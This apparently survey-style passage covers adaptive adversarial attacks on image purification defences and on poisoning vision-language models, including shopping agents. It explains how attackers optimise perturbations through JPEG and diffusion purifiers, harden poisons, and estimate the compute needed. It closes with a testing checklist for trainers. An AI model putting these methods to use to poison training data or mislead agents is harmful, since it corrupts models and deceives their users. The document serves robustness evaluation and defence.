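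Adding another perturbation can lower a worst-case score but not raise it, so the small drop at quality 50 means little. The larger drops at qualities 20 and 30 show that JPEG's earlier success came partly from using a setting the attacker had not prepared for. Standard JPEG did little better than the differentiable version used to make the perturbations, so that version was accurate enough for the attack.

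Very coarse compression still helped, with accuracy at 73% at quality 10, compared with 23% without a defence. This fits the calculation that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change very few coefficients at that quality. Hardening the perturbations against JPEG also did not protect them from strong diffusion purification, as the four-step purifier still kept accuracy at 88%.

Lin and colleagues also cite results from PRAC, an earlier attack on shopping agents. JPEG at quality 75 reduced its success rate against Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through JPEG raised the rate to 53.3%.

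### Why diffusion is harder to attack

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles for someone optimising a perturbation through a diffusion purifier.

The first difficulty is the length of the calculation. DiffPure can run its network a hundred times or more, and each run has tens of layers, so the gradient passes back through thousands of layers. If each denoising step shrinks the gradient by 5%, less than 1% of it is left after 100 steps, and if each step enlarges it by 5%, it grows more than 100-fold. Either makes small changes to the image hard to optimise.

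Memory is another obstacle, because the standard way to calculate a gradient stores the intermediate results of every step. The purifier also draws fresh noise each time, so a change that helps the attacker in one run may not help in the next.

Early tests used approximations to get around these obstacles. Some used BPDA and treated the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. The DiffPure tests used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. An inaccurate gradient weakens the attack, which makes the purifier look more effective than it is.

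Kang and colleagues calculated the gradient one segment at a time, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. This kept memory use almost constant, even for 1,000 steps. They gave the attack a second goal of making the partly denoised images differ from the noised images at the same noise level. This provides a useful gradient at intermediate steps that doesn't have to pass through the whole purifier.

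Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler method. They calculated gradients through a version of the purifier that removed the same total noise in fewer steps, and averaged the gradients over several random draws.

The two teams reached almost the same result against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 photos perturbed by 8/255 at inference. Kang and colleagues lowered a classifier's accuracy to 46.9%, from 70.6% under the older attack, and Lee and Kim lowered it to 46.8%, from 74.4%. Lee and Kim's attack also reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 24.1% against GDMP, a related purifier that guides the denoising. On ImageNet photos perturbed by 4/255, Kang and colleagues reduced accuracy with DiffPure from 40.9% to 28.1%.

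Even AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing classifier defences, can miss these weaknesses. It left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests, almost 17 points more than their own attack did. In Kang and colleagues' tests, attacks that did not use gradients left accuracy at about 83%. An attacker therefore gains a lot from being able to calculate gradients through the purifier or a close copy. This is often possible because many purifiers use public diffusion models.

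Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier, but its accuracy fell to about 20% when Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025, *Keep It Real*) attacked it in a small test with perturbations of 8/255.

### Learned compression and misleading gradients

*Keep It Real* mainly studies compression as a purifier. Räber and colleagues placed JPEG and several learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress images, in front of ImageNet classifiers.

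A ResNet-50 classifier had 70.3% accuracy on clean photos compressed with JPEG. Perturbations of 8/255 made without accounting for compression lowered this only to 60.8%. Räber and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate JPEG and used its gradients in the attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.24%.

Attacking a learned codec using its own gradients can make it seem more robust than it is. When Räber and colleagues attacked a codec called Hyperprior this way, accuracy stayed at 78.7%, the same as on clean photos. The attack did about equally well with random numbers in place of the gradients, so the gradients contained almost no useful information. With gradients from an imitation network, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

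Codecs that produced more realistic pictures were harder to attack. CRDR, a codec with adjustable realism, kept accuracy at 21.2% when realism was high and 8.6% when it was low. Räber and colleagues suggest that the plausible detail a realistic codec adds helps obscure the perturbation and keeps the image close to what the classifier saw in training. Diffusion purifiers also add realistic detail, so they may benefit in the same way.

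Much of this advantage disappeared when the attacker used more compute. The CRDR figures come from attacks with only 10 optimisation steps. At 400 steps, accuracy fell to 6.5% with high realism and 1.5% with low realism.

Compute also limits tests of diffusion purifiers. According to Räber and colleagues, Lee and Kim's purifier takes over 60 minutes to process 100 images on an RTX 3090 GPU, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. An attack has to run the purifier many times for each image, so researchers often test slow purifiers with few images and few optimisation steps. The resulting robustness figures may be too high.

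### Adaptive attacks on purifiers for VLMs

Lin and colleagues' shopping test used perturbations of up to 64/255, which are visible but leave the product recognisable. In the first version, the attacker knew the VLM but not the defence. In the second, the attacker also optimised a perturbation for each page through the defence. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose the right product.

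| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Attacker unaware of defence (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise, no denoising | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, fixed at step 200 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps, stronger noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG lost almost all of its benefit. Diffusion kept more, and the version with stronger noise, raised from step 200 to step 300 outside the attention mask, kept the most. The stronger noise reduced accuracy on clean pages by a further 2.3 points but raised accuracy under the adaptive attack by 23 points. On a smaller set of 20 pages, the adaptive attack lowered SSNI from 45% to 30% and DiffCAP from 25% to 10%.

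A better attack would probably lower accuracy under the diffusion defences further. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues tripled the number of optimisation steps and added a restart with a different method. Accuracy fell by another 15 points for diffusion fixed at step 200 and by 2.5 points for Divide and Conquer. When they varied the perturbation budget on 10 pages, accuracy for Divide and Conquer was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The fall at the largest budget shows that the attack could work despite purification. Accuracy may not have fallen between the two smaller budgets because of chance, with so few pages, or because the optimisation did not use the extra budget well.

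The four-step purifier's speed also helps an attacker, who has to backpropagate through only four network runs. Lin and colleagues did not test the 200-step version against an adaptive attack. Its extra steps should make it harder to optimise through directly, but an attacker could optimise against the four-step version instead, much as Lee and Kim did with their shorter purifier. Adding steps may therefore not make the defence safer.

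Against an attacker unaware of the defence, SSNI kept accuracy at 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for diffusion fixed at step 175. The gap was almost as large on 273 new pages. SSNI did better than diffusion fixed at SSNI's average level, about step 48, which kept accuracy at only 33.3%. Varying the noise therefore helped somewhat, but SSNI's noise levels were too low overall.

### How a poisoner's position differs

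A poisoner usually has only one attempt, whereas an attacker at inference can optimise against a particular defence and try again if the attack fails. In Xu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker adds examples to the training data but has no control over the model during or after training. The trainer can choose the purifier, its settings and the random numbers after the poisons are in the dataset.

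Keeping the settings secret helps less with JPEG than with diffusion. JPEG has one main setting, quality, and trainers would almost always choose a value between 10 and 95. Diffusion purifiers can differ in model, noise level, tiling and number of steps. Because a dataset may stay in use for years, the trainer can also apply a purifier that did not exist when the attacker made the poisons.

The attacker also has some advantages, since not every poison has to survive purification. If one Shadowcast poison in four stays fully effective and the rest become harmless, an attacker who needs 50 effective poisons can submit 200. Purifying the images again for each training pass can also help the attacker, because training then responds to the average effect over purification's random draws, which is close to what a hardened poison is optimised for.

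The attacker can also test poisons in advance. If the vision encoder is frozen and public, and the purifier is public too, the attacker can purify the poisons repeatedly and check the resulting features. The attacker has no access to the trained model, but feature collision does not require it.

Compute requirements do little to prevent an attacker from optimising poisons against a fast purifier. Lin and colleagues' four-step purifier takes about 0.24 seconds for a 336 by 336 image cut into four tiles. Calculating gradients might make each pass about four times as long. With the 2,000 optimisation steps that Xu and colleagues used, one poison would take roughly half an hour on an H100, compared with 86 seconds for an ordinary Shadowcast poison on a much weaker GPU. Fifty poisons would take about a day. Averaging over several noise draws per step would multiply these times. Lee and Kim's purifier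 takes 36 seconds per image, so running it 2,000 times would take 20 hours per poison, even without calculating gradients.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues optimised their VLM poisons through a diffusion purifier, so the closest evidence comes from attacks at inference time. Lin and colleagues cite PureProof, a 2026 attack on VLMs protected by two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP. It is designed for attackers who cannot inspect the target model and want a specific wrong answer. Poisoners also need a specific effect on a model they cannot inspect, so there is reason to expect that poisons can be made to survive diffusion purification. However, changing one answer at inference time would not prove that a perturbation can change what a model learns.

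An attacker can also redraw part of each image with a diffusion model instead of adding small perturbations, as Guo and colleagues did in CBV. A purifier may leave much of the redrawn region in place, so the attacker would have little need to optimise it to survive purification. Raising the noise level enough to erase the region would probably erase much of the genuine picture too.

### Tests for a trainer

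A trainer who wants to rely on purification should first attack their own pipeline. If the vision encoder is frozen, they can use the feature comparison described earlier to avoid most of the fine-tuning this test would otherwise need. The comparison should also measure the distance to the attacker's target.

1. Include the exact purifier in the optimisation, with its real image size, tiling and settings. Then make a second set of poisons hardened for a wide range of settings, as an attacker without inside knowledge would. The difference between the two shows how much the defence depends on secrecy.

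2. Try more than one way of calculating gradients. For JPEG, this could mean straight-through rounding and a network trained to imitate the compression. For diffusion, it could mean the full gradient and a version with fewer steps, both averaged over several noise draws.

3. Check that the attack itself works. It should succeed without the defence, and its success should level off as the number of optimisation steps grows. A very large perturbation budget should defeat almost any purifier. If it does not, the gradients are probably poor.

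4. Include coarse perturbations and images partly redrawn by a diffusion model. A purifier that passes only on fine, random-looking patterns has passed the easiest test.

5. Compare the purifier with simpler ones that do the same damage to clean images. An adaptive noise level should beat a fixed one, and diffusion should beat JPEG, before the trainer accepts the extra complexity or compute.

6. Fine-tune the VLM on the most successful poisons from these tests, at several poison rates and with every training image purified. Run the same training with purified clean images and with random perturbations of the same size, to separate the effect of surviving poison from damage done by the purifier.
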